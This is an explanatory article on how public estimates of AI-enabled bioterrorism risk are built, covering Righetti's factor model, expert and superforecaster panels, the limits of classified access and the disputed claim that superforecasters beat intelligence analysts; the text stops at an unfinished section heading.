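# Former intelligence officials and forecasters as substitutes for classified access in estimates of AI misuse

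## What is missing from a public estimate of AI misuse, and who is asked to fill the gap?

An estimate of AI misuse is a figure for how likely people are to use artificial intelligence to do serious, deliberate harm, such as an attack on a computer network or an engineered epidemic, and for how bad the harm would be. AI companies need these figures to decide what safeguards a model requires before release, and governments need them to decide what to demand of the companies.

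Some of the facts behind an estimate of AI misuse are public, but others are classified, which means a government legally restricts them to people with a security clearance and a need to know. A researcher at a university or think tank cannot, for example, read the files on a plot that police recently broke up. Researchers have therefore asked for probabilities from panels of people whose experience or skill might make up for the missing files.

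### The parts of the estimate

Estimates of misuse usually break the question into factors and multiply them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for a scenario in which a "lone wolf" (one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation) makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model starts with the number of people who have the necessary training and money. It multiplies this by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

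Suppose 100,000 people could make a dangerous virus without being arrested, and the attempt rate, the number of people per million who try such an attack in a year, is 0.1. That gives 100,000 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If one attempt in five starts an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.2 percent. Raising the attempt rate to 1 per million, with no change in the technology, increases that probability to about 2 percent.

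AI enters the estimate mainly through uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Righetti ties laboratory uplift to a trial of whether access to AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce an influenza virus within three months. AI might also affect motive by bringing biological attacks to the attention of people who would not otherwise have considered them.

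Public evidence on these factors is very uneven.

| Part of the estimate | Righetti's rating of the public evidence | What there is to go on |
|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | High | Degree statistics and wealth surveys |
| Success in the laboratory | Low | Experts disagree; trials with novices may help |
| Getting past screening, police and other obstacles | Medium | No direct data, but databases of past plots |
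| Attempt rate | Low | Experts disagree; security agencies may have private data |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low | No public estimate, though the extremes have bounds |
| Deaths in an epidemic | High | Records of natural pandemics |

A low rating can reflect a lack of published research rather than secrecy. Evidence on laboratory success was thin in 2025 because hardly anyone had published an experiment, and new experiments can fill that gap. Public databases of attempts, however, can miss plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned, and Righetti expects government agencies to have more ways than outsiders to narrow the estimate of the attempt rate. The same applies to how often attempts fail because somebody intervenes, since a quiet disruption may leave no public record, unlike an arrest that ends in a trial.

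A speech on 13 October 2026 by Ken McCallum, the head of the British domestic intelligence service MI5, shows how little the public can learn about a foiled plot. According to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, he said that MI5 had investigated a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain, and that the investigation enabled a foreign partner to prevent a lethal attack. McCallum's quoted remarks name no country, target or weapon. Someone compiling a database of foiled plots could enter the case, but would have to leave most of the columns blank, and might not have known about it at all if McCallum hadn't mentioned it.

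Governments publish some conclusions without the secret evidence behind them, such as Britain's terrorism threat level. According to ProtectUK, a police-run counter-terrorism site, the people who set the level weigh the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and the timescale. The British government admits in the Cabinet Office's *Threat Levels* that the information "may well be incomplete", so people with full access are estimating too.

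AI capabilities used to be the most public part of the estimate, because companies publish many of their own test results. In the United States, some of this information is now becoming classified. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold for special treatment. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the voluntary framework for this testing.

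The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within the US standards institute, tests models for biological, chemical and cyber risks before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But any test may lag behind what it measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that participants in a workshop on AI and biology repeatedly raised the gap between what testers can demonstrate about a model and what the newest systems can do in practice.

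Some of the missing evidence is not classified. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, and Righetti mentions private studies of how easily a buyer can get around the screening. A biosecurity specialist who has seen one of those studies is a better source on this than a former intelligence official, who has no particular advantage.

### Clearance and need to know

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic US rules on secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes their purpose as making it less likely that people or foreign nations will get government information without authorisation and use it to harm national security. The order has three levels, based on the damage that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally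 grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials may classify information on subjects that include intelligence sources and methods and the development or use of weapons of mass destruction. Much of what an estimator would like to know about would-be attackers falls under one of these two subjects.

A person can have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (what people ordinarily mean by a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. They have a need to know if someone in the executive branch has determined that they require that particular information to carry out or assist a lawful government function.

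Outsiders tend to overlook the last condition. A naval analyst with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read the file on a terrorist cell. A think tank's forecasting study does not count as a government function merely because its subject is national security, so a panel member who still holds a clearance cannot look up the answer. Officials who leave an agency also may not take classified information with them.

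Researchers learn little by requesting the records. When a record's existence is itself secret, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. Waiting for declassification can work, but it takes too long for a forecast about AI in 2028. If officials cannot set an earlier release date, a 2009 White House order makes ten years the normal term and allows up to 25, with longer protection for human sources and key weapon designs.

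### Who sits on the panels

Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people and combining them. It predates the current worry about AI. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which US senator Richard Lugar asked experts how likely a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack was over the next five years. Recent work on AI misuse draws on former officials, specialists and superforecasters.

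The argument for asking former officials is that they have seen classified information. Someone who spent years reading reports on hostile groups may have a sense of how often such groups show interest in biology and how often that interest leads to anything. An estimate based on this experience is a classified-informed judgment, meaning an opinion shaped by secret information that the person is not allowed to disclose. The official gives a number or a ranking without explaining the reasons for it.

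A panel's title is not enough to establish how much classified material its members have seen. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, had 111 respondents, who were current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts. Nearly a quarter had served in government for 20 years or more. Forty-seven percent had worked in the defence department and 36 percent in the State Department, compared with 21 percent in the intelligence agencies and 6 percent in the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States. Many people in the larger groups will have read intelligence in their jobs. But few respondents came from the FBI, the agency most likely to know about a foiled domestic plot, and long service in arms control or procurement does not reveal the attempt rate.

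Specialists contribute knowledge of a field such as virology, biosecurity or terrorism. They can judge whether a laboratory step is hard, whether a published protocol leaves something out, and whether a test of an AI model measures a skill that matters. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most held doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. These credentials don't show that a person is good at estimating probabilities. A virologist may know exactly why an experiment fails but have no practice in telling a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 one.

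Superforecasters offer that kind of practice. They are generalists selected for their record of highly accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and the same study included 22 people with strong results in geopolitical tournaments. They look for comparable past events, start from how often those occurred, and adjust. Their admirers also say they have beaten intelligence analysts who have classified access, but this claim is usually treated with too little care.

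The groups overlap, since a retired official may be a microbiologist and a biosecurity researcher may once have held a clearance. Studies sort people by why they were invited, which does not always accurately describe what they know.

### Asking for forecasts and scoring them

A usable forecast begins with a question that has a date and a threshold. "Will AI lead to bioterrorism?" has neither, so two people could argue forever about whether it had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Righetti's estimate is for an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people and is caused by a lone wolf, so the two probabilities aren't directly comparable.

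The answer to that question, with no extra assumption about AI, is the baseline risk. A conditional forecast adds an assumption, for example by estimating how likely the epidemic is in 2028 if AI models have passed a certain virology test by early 2026. If AI passes the test early, it has probably also advanced faster in other ways, and a careful forecaster will count those too. The gap between the two estimates is therefore not quite a measure of the danger that the test result creates.

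Conditional forecasts are most useful when people commit to them before the results are known, because they can't then adjust their reasoning to suit the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one such exercise. Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and wanted forecasters to register in advance how each possible result would change their view of biological risk.

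Some panels answer once, while those in a Delphi study answer in rounds, seeing the group's anonymous answers in between and revising their own if they wish. In both cases, researchers need a rule for combining the answers into one number, a step called aggregation. Suppose nine panelists give these invented answers, in percent: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1, 3 and 10. The median, or middle answer, is 0.4, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, runs from 0.1 to 1. The mean is about 1.7, more than four times the median, because one person answered 10. Using the median keeps that answer from distorting the result if the person misread the question, but it discards almost all the information in the answer if the person is the only panelist who has worked on the problem inside government.

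The standard measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80 percent chance, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

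The Brier score separates good forecasters from bad ones over hundreds of questions, but it barely distinguishes between them on rare disasters. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of an epidemic attack at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, a tenfold disagreement with large consequences for policy. In a year without an attack, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001, which is practically a tie, and decades may pass without an attack. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, for much the same point, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past yields little signal. Superforecasters therefore come to this question with reputations earned on elections, wars and prices, because almost nobody has a record of forecasting such attacks.

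### Two meanings of "substitute"

People who call a panel a substitute for classified access may mean that the panel's probabilities are as accurate as those of people who have read the files. Or they may mean that the panel passes on what those people know, so that some information from the files affects the public estimate, even if it only shifts a number slightly.

A panel can make accurate forecasts without conveying any classified information. Forecasters who know only that a certain kind of attack has been rare for fifty years might score as well as an analyst who reads intercepted messages every morning, if in most years the messages would not change the analyst's estimate. Classified information can also make a panel's estimate worse. A former official may remember a real plot and raise the probability too far because the memory is vivid.

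Accuracy can be tested, at least in principle, by putting the same questions to people with and without access and comparing their scores. It is harder to test whether a panel passes on classified knowledge. Suppose two worlds have identical public records, but in one the security services secretly stopped six attempts at a biological attack last year, and in the other there were none to stop. A panel without access would give the same estimate in both worlds. That estimate may be sensible, but it contains no information about the six attempts. A panel of former officials would give different estimates only if some members had held jobs where they learned of the attempts and let that knowledge affect their answers. Readers of the published median cannot tell whether that happened.

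## Which parts of the estimate depend most on secret information?

A secret count of foiled attempts, like the six in the example above, changes a public estimate only to the extent that the estimate depends on the number of attempts. Readers can easily check this in Righetti's model of a lone-wolf epidemic by changing the number for each factor. Classified files would help most with the attempt rate, somewhat with the chance that an attacker gets past the police and other obstacles, and little with the other four factors.

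### The model's numbers

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by education and estimates most factors separately for each. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the baseline and the second applies to a scenario with much more capable AI.

| Factor | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
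| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

In the AI scenario, models have passed two tests. One is the laboratory trial described earlier. In the other, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. Nobody in this scenario has added safeguards in response.

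In the baseline calculation, 20 percent of the 150,000 biologists is 30,000, and 67 percent of those is about 20,000 people who could succeed. At 0.3 attempts a year per million people, they make 0.006 attempts a year. The graduates add 0.0016 and the other people 0.0005, for a total of about 0.008, or one attempt by a capable person about every 120 years. If one release in five becomes an epidemic, the annual risk is 0.16 percent.

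Righetti's published baseline is 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. The published figure for the AI scenario is about 1 percent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 percent, whereas multiplying the numbers in the table gives 1.14 percent. The two differ because the published results are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every factor from its range. The gap is wider for deaths, where multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750 a year but the published figure is 2,000 (14,000 with AI). The likely reason is that a few enormous epidemics pull the 2.5 million average far above the median.

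Biologists with PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth, and the graduates account for 60 percent. An agency that wanted to improve the baseline estimate would therefore look for radicalised biologists, but the AI estimate depends on a much larger and more ordinary group.

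The scenario also doubles the attempt rate for the two less trained groups, because more people may try if they expect to succeed. The doubling is Righetti's judgment. If attempt rates stayed at baseline, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

### The eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, eleven people read a draft of the analysis and filled in their own numbers. Six were specialists, and Righetti deliberately included people who had published different views. The other five were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended them for the quality of their answers in its larger 2025 survey, which Righetti co-wrote. The specialists received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each for a suggested five hours of work.

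The reviewers gave a low and a high value for each factor. They then saw the result the model calculated from their inputs and could override it with a final estimate that took everything into account. Afterwards they read a summary of the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

The reviewers' median for the baseline was 0.1 percent a year, with a range of 0.01 to 1 percent. For the AI scenario it was 0.6 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent. Both medians are slightly below Righetti's figures. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and people tend to stay near a number they have already seen. Righetti accepted this risk of anchoring in order to have reviewers who knew the evidence.

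Individual reviewers were much further apart than the medians suggest. On some factors, one person's entire range lay above another's. On the attempt rate, four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely than others to radicalise, while two argued that they were more likely. The median superforecaster's range for graduates was about three times as high as Righetti's.

The six specialists worked at universities, consultancies, the think tank RAND and an AI research organisation, and none of their short biographies in the report mentions an intelligence agency. Some of the six may still have seen classified work. But if neither Righetti nor the reviewers knew about a set of foiled plots, their agreement is not evidence about those plots.

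### Factors that classified files would barely change

Righetti estimates the number of people with the training and money by counting the Americans who have both and multiplying by about four to cover the world. The range for biologists is wide, from 40,000 to 400,000, but better foreign degree statistics, which are not secret, would narrow it. Righetti also checked the totals against a biosecurity consultancy's work, which is confidential for commercial reasons.

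Researchers can measure laboratory success with trials. How long an attacker keeps trying before giving up is the one part of the estimate that security services might know more about. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who try for one month would continue for three months, and that 8 percent would continue for a year. The evidence includes published accounts of past plots, a survey of forecasters and, as a rough check, studies of dieters and gym members. Police files on plotters who lost interest would be better evidence than those studies.

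The estimate of a 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic depends partly on unpublished information, mostly held by biologists rather than intelligence agencies. Righetti drew heavily on private conversations with specialists, left the details out because they are sensitive, and offered to share more with some decision-makers. Classified research might help slightly, but it can't settle the question. Righetti quotes a 2016 review by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which concluded that nobody could predict from animal studies exactly how well a virus would spread among people. The range is also fairly narrow, at 10 to 40 percent, so even a definite answer would at most halve or double the estimated risk.

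The number of deaths is much more uncertain, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. But Righetti takes the figures from public studies of natural epidemics, including one that covers outbreaks since 1600.

### Getting past the police

Classified files would be more useful for estimating how many capable attackers would fail for practical reasons, such as getting caught. Righetti looks at a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45 percent) succeeded. For biological weapons, 26 of 130 attempts (20 percent) succeeded. These rates may be too high for attempts in general, because successes are easier to notice than failures.

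Security services know about more of the failed plots than the public does, and they know how each one came to light. A database would count both a plotter who told a friend and a plotter whom the police found through a secret source as failures, but only the first case suggests that other plotters would make the same mistake. The services' files are still incomplete, because they lack the plots that nobody detected. Some other relevant evidence is in private studies, which several respondents to the 2025 survey cited.

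### The attempt rate

Righetti counts someone as attempting an attack if they spend at least a month in a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. For biologists with PhDs, the best guess is 0.3 per million, with a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3. Righetti names this range as one of the main reasons the final results are so uncertain.

No terrorist has caused an epidemic in this way, so Righetti looks for comparable events. The database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. Where their education is known, at least half had a degree. That gives six or seven people among about 21 million graduates over 30 years, or roughly 0.01 per million a year. Righetti also considers plots to assassinate a US president, for which the main text gives about 0.1 per million, and chooses a value for graduates between the two, 0.03.

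The assassination figure appears to contain a mistake. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year). The appendix gives one plot per 400 million, which matches 32 plots among some 175 million adults since the Second World War. The correct rate is then about 0.0025 per million person-years, roughly thirty times lower than the main text's. The appendix also reaches an overall best guess of one in a billion, again about thirty times below the rate the model uses for graduates. The public evidence is thin enough to support either number, even before considering what the secret evidence might add.

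The respondents to the 2025 survey gave much higher answers, centred on about 10 per million for trained biologists. Righetti treated these as an upper limit and suspected that some people had misread the question. The suspicion is reasonable, since two people answered 1 in 1,000. But a respondent who knew of several secret plots and could not mention them might also have given a very high number, and Righetti would have had no good way to distinguish that answer from a misreading.

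Even a complete archive of the secret files would leave the rate of attempts among biologists uncertain. Over 20 years, 150,000 biologists make 3 million person-years, so Righetti's best guess implies about one attempt in that time. If the archive contained none, a rate above 1 per million would look unlikely, because a rate that high would have produced three or more attempts on average. The top of the range would fall from 3 to about 1 per million, but the bottom would not change. The archive would be more informative about graduates. At 0.03 per million, 20 million graduates would make about 12 attempts in 20 years, which is enough to estimate a rough average rate.

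### What ricin shows about hidden attempts

Righetti uses ricin, a plant poison, to show how far the public record might fall short. About eight incidents in the United States this century are publicly known, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true rate of intended use is more than ten a year, over thirty times as high. That judgment is informed by classified information if it comes from case files, but it could also come from informal conversations or a broader definition of intent.

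The public count of eight is too low. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts*, a selected timeline, lists about a dozen American cases between 2003 and 2021. Frontline's *wmd-related cases since 9/11* adds a man convicted in Washington State in 2003, and the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page adds a man sentenced in 2020 for trying to get ricin. That makes about fourteen cases in 25 years, or 0.56 a year, so ten a year would be about eighteen times the public rate. Part of the apparent thirtyfold gap therefore comes from public cases that the count missed, rather than from secrecy.

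Many of these people had no interest in mass murder. According to Frontline, prosecutors suspected that the man in Washington State planned to kill his wife. CNN's list includes a 70-year-old who tested ricin on other residents of her retirement community and a Florida man who planned to kill a former partner. In spring 2013, officials including President Obama received ricin letters from three unrelated sources, and the ADL's *Extremists and the Ricin Threat* notes that none of the suspects seemed to hold an extreme ideology. Counting every ricin case gives a much higher attempt rate than counting only those aimed at killing many people.

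The FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate is a likely place to find unpublished cases. According to the Justice Department, the bureau set it up in 2006 to combine investigation with intelligence analysis. But its files may also be incomplete. According to an FBI report quoted by Righetti, there is "no mandatory incident reporting requirement" when state or local authorities deal with a crime that appears to be ideological. If a local police force stops a plot and tells nobody, a former federal official won't know about it.

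Insiders can also count too many plots. The blog emptywheel pointed out that several of the FBI weapons cases on one list were stings set up by informants or undercover agents. Without the sting, some of those suspects might never have attempted anything. When a former official gives a number of foiled plots, it helps to ask whether it includes stings.

An official's knowledge can also go out of date. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 recorded incidents worldwide, with a peak of 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. An official who retired in 2016 and assumed the rate hadn't changed would have overestimated the 2020 figure by a factor of at least six. Righetti likewise warns that terrorism comes in waves, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

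### A thirtyfold undercount in the model

Ricin does not spread from person to person, so the undercount for ricin is not an estimate of the undercount for epidemic attacks. As an illustration, though, the table multiplies every group's attempt rate by thirty and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

| Result | Righetti's estimate | With thirty times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 4.4% |
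| Annual risk of an epidemic, AI scenario | 1.05% | 27% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Deaths a year, AI scenario | 14,000 | 420,000 |

(Thirty times 1.05 percent is 31.5 percent, but some years would have more than one epidemic, so the chance of at least one is 27 percent.)

The new baseline of 4.4 percent is about three times the top of Righetti's 90 percent range. Experience does not rule it out, because even at 4.4 percent a year, there would be about a one in three chance of no such epidemic in the past 25 years.

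Righetti ran a more limited test that raised the attempt rate only for graduates, also about thirtyfold, to 1 per million. Estimated deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When Righetti also assumed that about 10 percent of graduates could make a virus, deaths rose above 100,000 because the two changes multiply.

The thirtyfold calculation probably overstates the risk. Righetti already makes some allowance for unrecorded attempts, so correcting for them again counts some of them twice. If the model's rates apply to everyone in the three groups, including the great majority who could never succeed, then about 2.6 people a year worldwide start an attempt. That is several times the rate in the public record, which has 13 cases in three decades. Thirty times as many would be about 80 people a year, and that many plots would very likely have left more public evidence.

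A foiled plot counts as both an attempt and a failure. Suppose the public record contains 10 attempts, of which 2 succeeded, and classified files contain another 290, all unsuccessful. Including them raises the attempt rate thirtyfold but lowers the success rate from 20 percent to less than 1 percent, and the number of successful attacks is still 2. Someone who corrects only the attempt rate will think the danger is thirty times greater, although it is unchanged.

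This changes if AI would have helped the people who failed. If most of the 290 gave up because they lacked laboratory skills, a capable AI system might enable them to succeed next time. If the police caught them because they boasted to friends, laboratory help would make little difference. A former official who could explain in general terms why plots fail might therefore be more useful for estimating AI misuse than one who could only give the number of plots.

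The estimate also depends on which groups the undetected plotters belong to. In the published estimates, AI increases the annual risk about sevenfold, and this ratio stays roughly the same if attempts are undercounted by the same factor in all three groups. But if only the biologists' attempt rate is thirty times too low, recalculating from the model's best guesses gives an increase of about twofold, because most of the attackers would already be skilled. If only the graduates' rate is too low by that factor, the increase is about twentyfold.

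### Whether to put a number on it at all

Some critics think nobody should calculate risks like these. Attacks are too rare to show whose probabilities are right, as the Brier scores earlier illustrated, and similar methods can produce very different answers. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached contrasting conclusions. Unlike earthquakes, attackers also respond to circumstances. The attempt rate may rise because the chance of success has risen, so estimating the two separately and multiplying them is risky.

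Multiplying many factors can push an estimate too low, because the few people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually able and determined, and so more likely to get past the next obstacle. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and raised some of the numbers to allow for it, using judgment rather than a formula. One reviewer complained that laboratory and practical success were "too intertwined" to separate. The model also leaves out states, larger groups and other weapons, so even a perfect version would cover only part of the biological risk from AI.

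The argument for calculating anyway is that companies and governments have to choose safeguards now, and doing nothing also assumes something about the risk. Explicit numbers also let people who disagree see which factor they disagree about. Righetti does not treat the result as precise, and cites researchers who recommend "semi-quantitative" analysis of terrorism, in which numbers accompany a written account of the threat. The attempt rate needs such an account more than any other factor. If a panel member answers 10 per million where the model uses 0.3, the reader needs to know what kind of attempt they had in mind, how recent their knowledge is and whether they counted plots that had no chance of success.

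## Do forecasters without clearances match analysts who have them?

The secrecy of the files behind the attempt rate would matter much less if skilled forecasters could match cleared analysts just by reading the news. No published study has compared superforecasters with intelligence analysts who have classified access, despite a popular claim that superforecasters beat them by 30 percent. The closest study suggests that a crowd without clearances did about as well as a crowd of analysts when both used prediction markets. But its questions were about events that would soon be public, such as missile tests, while foiled plots often stay secret.

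### How a leaked figure became common knowledge

From 2010 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Several research teams recruited volunteers and looked for the best way to combine their probability estimates. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters and grouped them into teams.

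In 2010, IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched a prediction market for intelligence analysts on a classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60 percent. The analysts traded points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

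David Ignatius reported the 30 percent figure in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column about National Security Agency surveillance published on 1 November 2013. He cited an unnamed participant in the project, who said the top forecasters had beaten "the average for intelligence community analysts" by about 30 percent, although the analysts had access to intercepted messages and other classified material. Readers could not check this comparison because much of the information about the analysts' market was classified.

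The claim changed as other people repeated it. In April 2014, NHPR's radio story *So You Think You're Smarter Than A CIA Agent* (2014) applied the 30 percent figure to a team of superforecasters that included a pharmacist from Maryland. A day later, Business Insider's *Huge Experiment Finds Regular Folks Predict World Events Better Than CIA Agents* (2014) applied it to the pharmacist alone, describing her as 30 percent more accurate than professional intelligence officers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) called the losing side "professional CIA analysts", although the market served several agencies. Random House, which published Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, advertised that superforecasters had beaten the analysts' "collective judgment".

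That last change makes the claim much stronger. A group's combined forecast is usually much better than its average member's because individual errors partly cancel. If Ignatius's source meant that teams of superforecasters beat the average individual analyst, the result would be unsurprising, and a team of analysts might have done the same.

Tetlock has also described the result more narrowly. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat the analysts' prediction market "by 25 or 30 percent". That comparison is between the whole project and a market, not between superforecasters and individual analysts.

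### The study behind the public version

The numbers people now cite come from a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They used 139 questions that ran both in the competition and on the analysts' market from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's most accurate method had an average error score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, which is 34.7 percent lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

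The 34.7 percent is a difference in Brier scores, not in how often the project was right. Suppose the analysts' market gave a 70 percent chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.09. A score 34.7 percent lower is about 0.059, which a forecaster would get by saying about 76 percent.

The winning method, All Surveys Logit, combined the latest probabilities from some of the people who had answered the project's polls, giving more weight to those with a better record, more expertise and a more promising psychological profile. It then "extremized" the combined forecast by moving it closer to 0 or 1. One common formula replaces a probability p with pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is a number above 1 that researchers choose to fit past results. If a is 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. The justification is that people who independently arrive at 70 percent often have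 different pieces of evidence, and someone who had all the pieces would be more confident than any of them.

This processing does not depend on whether the forecasters have clearances. Goldstein and colleagues could have tried something similar on analysts if the agencies had polled them instead of having them trade in a prediction market.

### What produced the lead

Goldstein's study did not isolate the superforecasters. In a comment on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), an online review of the evidence, Oliver pointed out that the polls included thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. The reviewers at first disagreed, relying on a 2017 article, co-written by Mellers and Tetlock, that cited the study as showing that superforecasters beat analysts by roughly 30 percent. They revised their text after the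 discussion. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

The same review, written for the consultancy Arb Research, points to a rarely mentioned comparison in Goldstein's study. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, whose traders had no special access to secret information, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. The project's forecasters on average did notably worse than the analysts' market. The project's large lead therefore appeared only when the researchers compared its best poll-processing method with the analysts' market. The reviewers are 85 percent confident that this difference in method explains part of the lead.

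The two markets are the best public evidence on whether access helps, because they used the same basic method. The analysts had classified reports and professional experience, but they did about as well as the volunteers. On this set of questions, either the classified information added little or the analysts used it poorly. One possible reason is the secrecy heuristic, the tendency to trust information more because it is secret.

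Even this comparison doesn't show what the best analysts could have done. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, noted in the same discussion that intelligence analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered the whole world. An expert on the politics of the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, but nobody outside the agencies knows whether they more often stayed within their fields or treated the market as a break from work and tried something new.

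Markets also need plenty of trading to produce good prices, and a classified network limits who can trade. Ruhl writes in the white paper that such markets need automated trading rules to make up for having few participants. If the analysts' market had too few active traders on some questions, its prices would have reflected less than the analysts knew.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after seeing the results. The best of twenty will look a little better than it is, because luck helps decide which one comes first. They replied that several other methods came within 2 percent of it, so this problem is probably small.

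### Good Judgment's reply

Two managers at Good Judgment, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, answered the criticism in an online post. They agreed that they had no data comparing the accuracy of individual superforecasters and individual analysts, and admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. But they defended the 34.7 percent result as a fair comparison of the project's best methods with the analysts' market.

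They also offered an indirect comparison. The following year, the project gave superforecasters their own prediction market and found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit was 34.7 percent better than the analysts' market, so if the superforecasters' market was as good as All Surveys Logit, it was probably better than the analysts' market too.

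This is a reasonable argument, and it weakens the idea that the aggregation method, All Surveys Logit, produced the whole lead, since a market of superforecasters apparently did well without it. But the argument combines results from different years and different questions, and failing to find a significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. It also compares people whom the project had selected for accuracy with everyone who used the analysts' market. A fairer comparison would be with the most accurate 2 percent of the analysts, working together in teams.

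Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also say that the project was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the four other teams in the competition, which used volunteers too. Groups without privileged access therefore differed from each other by as much as the project differed from the analysts. This is another reason not to attribute the 34.7 percent gap between the project and the analysts to the project's lack of classified access.

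Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also found that fewer than 20 percent of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out, so the column's figure can't have come from the finished study. They don't know whether Ignatius's source was instead describing the previous year, when superforecasters answered more than 100 questions. If that comparison exists, nobody has published it. The original claim could still be true, but Goldstein's study cannot confirm it.

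### Forecasts in intelligence reports

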